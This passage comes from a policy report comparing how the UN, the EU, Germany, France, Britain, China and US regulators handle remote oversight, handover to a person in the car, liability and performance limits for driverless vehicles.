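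This could affect what companies put in their safety cases. One manufacturer might treat its remote staff as part of the system and include their training, workload and error rate, while another might treat them as customer service and leave them out. Without a definition, an approval authority would find it harder to object to the omission.

The UN forum plans to adopt a guidance document in March 2027 to help authorities interpret the rules. According to an earlier draft, negotiators had not agreed on definitions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposed replacement explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing in the regulation. Both terms describe a situation in which the system needs support with a tactical decision but continues to do the whole driving task.

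That is roughly what this field calls remote assistance. But Wolf and colleagues use "remote intervention" for overriding a vehicle, so a company and a regulator could use the same phrase for different jobs.

In October, Britain proposed four categories for the next version of the rules: remote termination, remote fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. A fleet manager would observe vehicles without driving them. Britain suggests agreeing on definitions first, without new obligations. Negotiators might then add requirements for how a vehicle behaves when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened during San Francisco's blackout.

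The group responsible for the next version is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists a target of January 2028 for intermediate drafts and a deadline of January 2029 for final ones. A binding UN requirement on unanswered requests is therefore unlikely before late 2028, by which time Waymo plans to have many more cars.

The guidance also leaves a gap over where a vehicle may stop. Its drafters removed text about the choice of stopping place and postponed the question of collisions in which that choice plays a part. The postponed work concerns only collisions that involve the automated vehicle, so it would not cover the crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, where two other vehicles collided as one tried to get around a stopped Waymo car.

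### Handing control to a person in the car

Regulation 185 has more detailed rules for a fallback user in the driver's seat, but several governments want to tighten them. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a set of proposals in September and October. Under these, a car that hands over control would have to:

- give a visual warning together with sound or vibration throughout the handover, and strengthen it if the person does not respond
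- switch off any films or games that the car provides only during automated driving
- reduce its own steering and braking gradually as the person takes over
- stop safely if the person is still not ready when the time runs out

The car could also take back control if the person was not driving safely. The proposals would also change the test of readiness from contact with the steering wheel to whether the person was in a position to use the controls, was looking at the relevant areas and had responded appropriately.

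In Karimi and colleagues' simulator experiment, some drivers took over in time but still crashed. A car that kept some control until the driver was coping might have prevented some of those crashes, although nobody has tested the proposed rules against those cases.

### How countries assign the human's role

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires the absence of unreasonable risk and suggests, as an indication only, a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, compared with one per 91 million on American roads in 2025. A fleet would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit, so nobody could verify this before launch.

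The EU rules also define a remote intervention operator, who may help the vehicle but not drive it. A March 2026 amendment added technical requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself with nobody inside (European Commission).

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes and can switch the automated driving off. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence.

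Germany requires a driverless vehicle to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people and bring itself to a minimal risk condition instead. It must also enter that condition if its radio connection fails. The first rule would prevent a repeat of the wrong answer in Austin only if the car recognised that passing the bus was dangerous. The rule on lost connections keeps a vehicle from driving on without its supervisor, but it also means a mobile network failure could stop every driverless vehicle in a city at once.

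France allows driverless passenger services on routes or in zones that the operator has defined beforehand. The law requires the service to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing transport, which is known as the GAMAB principle. Anyone who intervenes remotely needs a special authorisation and a driving licence. The manufacturer can be criminally liable if the automated system causes a death or injury while driving and a court finds the manufacturer at fault.

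Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility among the company behind the driving system, the fleet operator and the occupants, as Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* (2026) explains. A "user-in-charge" must take over when the vehicle signals a handover, but has immunity for how it drove before then. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The government is still writing the detailed regulations, and more are due in 2027.

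In Britain, the vehicle's insurer compensates crash victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault before they are paid (Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing*). From January 7, 2027, Britain will also restrict marketing that suggests driver-assistance systems can drive themselves (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*). This should help with overtrust caused by marketing, but not with the kind that develops over months of faultless driving.

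China's representative told UN negotiators in January 2026 that its new national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detail. China has also gone further than the others on staffing. Transport ministry guidelines from December 2023 allow driverless taxis to use remote safety staff in designated areas, but require at least one person for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70.

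In the United States, states decide who may operate a driverless service. Texas is introducing licensing and requiring emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies in California must also direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of receiving an official message.

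| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Required human role | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Competent and careful driver; no unreasonable risk | Fallback user if the design needs one; remote roles mostly undefined | Left to national law |
| European Union | No unreasonable risk; indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours | Remote operator if the design needs one, who may not drive | National law; the manufacturer for defects |
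| Germany | Obeys traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition by itself | Technical supervisor | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault |
| France | At least as safe overall as comparable transport | Authorised remote operator | Insurer compensates; manufacturer can face criminal liability |
| Britain | Careful and competent driver | User-in-charge or licensed operator | Insurer first; the authorised company answers for the driving |
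| China | National rules based on the global regulation | At least one remote person per three taxis, under the 2023 guidelines | Varies; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays first |
| Texas | Company attests that the vehicle can obey traffic law and stop safely | No fixed remote role or ratio | Owner of the driving system for traffic offences; ordinary injury law |
| California | Company certifies that the vehicle is safe for public roads | Communication link to remote staff | Manufacturer receives traffic notices; ordinary injury law |

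No jurisdiction in the table requires absolute safety, and only the EU sets a numerical threshold. Their rules for the human supervisor differ much more. Germany specifies what the supervisor can do, France who may do the job, and China how many people must do it. None of these rules limits how often the supervisor may be wrong.

Liability becomes harder to assign when one company makes the driving system and another makes the car. Britain is examining whether authorities could approve the driving system as a separate unit under Regulation 185. Authorities would then not have to assess the same system again in every model of car, but the British paper lists unclear legal responsibility among the disadvantages.

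### What Washington requires

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds an unreasonable risk. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights. A company that adds automated driving to an ordinary car, as Waymo has done, therefore needs no federal approval of how the car drives, though it would need an exemption to remove the steering wheel.

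On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted one to Zoox, whose robotaxis have neither a steering wheel nor pedals. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). It can charge for rides once it has state and local approval. Its owner, Amazon, hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year, so the limit could soon restrict the service.

The law offers four grounds for an exemption. One is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption, which need not mean as safe as a careful driver. NHTSA used to set fixed conditions for the life of an exempted vehicle. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new system of operating permissions that the agency can widen or change as the technology develops.

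Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had supplied promises without detailed evidence of safe operation. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, answered concerns about robotaxis in general by pointing to the agency's investigations and recalls. These can correct a fault, but usually only after it has appeared on the road.

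NHTSA has also proposed changing the brake standard so that vehicles without driver controls would no longer need a brake pedal. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), stopping distances would stay the same, and onboard systems would have to control the brakes, so a vehicle that could brake only on outside commands would not qualify. This is one of the few federal proposals that would limit dependence on a remote link, but it does not regulate the people who oversee vehicles remotely. The Brake Report gives August 26, 2026, as the extended deadline for comments.

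No binding federal rule sets qualifications, staffing or response times for remote assistants. Senator Markey asked NHTSA in March to investigate their work (Markey, 2026). In July, the agency began preparing its first new guidance on automated driving since 2017 (NHTSA, *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*). The guidance will be voluntary and may include a chapter on remote assistance. Comments are open until July 31, 2027. NHTSA is also working on a national performance standard through a three-year partnership with an SAE affiliate.

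The agency has been more forceful about emergencies. On July 8, it warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, but set no performance standard. Representative Kevin Mullin then introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and let authorities close an area to automated vehicles for up to 72 hours. Companies would have two minutes to comply with a closure. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards, and companies that broke the rules could face civil penalties.

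Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wants Congress to raise the limits on deployment and create a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. His plan would also require safety management systems. A single national system would spare companies from meeting different rules in each state. But if Congress removed state powers before NHTSA had a performance standard, it would leave very few rules in place. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

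### Should the limits be binding?

The best argument for binding limits is that few companies accept voluntary ones. NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would report and publish more information in exchange for possible exemptions. Carmakers replied that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council, an American safety charity, asked the agency to make the programme mandatory. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join.

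State transport departments, through their association, also asked NHTSA to define levels of oversight, the safety data it requires and the conditions for expanding or restricting a service, according to AASHTO Journal. Without such conditions, a company can add thousands of cars before anyone outside it knows whether its remote centre could handle a blackout.

Opponents of fixed limits can argue that a regulator may choose the wrong number or measure the wrong thing. A 250-millisecond limit on network delay would rule out Motional's reported 300 milliseconds, although the extra 50 hardly matters to a stationary car. A fixed staffing ratio has the same problem, since the number of agents a fleet needs varies with its requests. NHTSA similarly found fixed operating conditions impractical for software whose abilities change over a vehicle's life.

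Demanding years of driving before launch would delay safer vehicles, which is a good reason not to demand it. But the harm of delay is a weak reason to keep request rates secret, because publishing a number the company already has would not take any cars off the road.

Limits on results avoid many of these problems. A regulator could limit how long a driverless car may block a traffic lane while it waits for help, and let the company decide whether to add staff, improve its software or have the car pull over before asking. Mullin's 30-second limit for answering the hotline is a rule of this kind. A company that left a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes, as Waymo did in San Francisco, would have broken it, whatever its staffing ratio.

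Such a limit would have to exclude stops that traffic law requires, and the car would have to recognise those stops. Otherwise, a car that had stopped for a school bus and had 60 seconds to clear the lane might drive off without an answer, which would be more dangerous than waiting.
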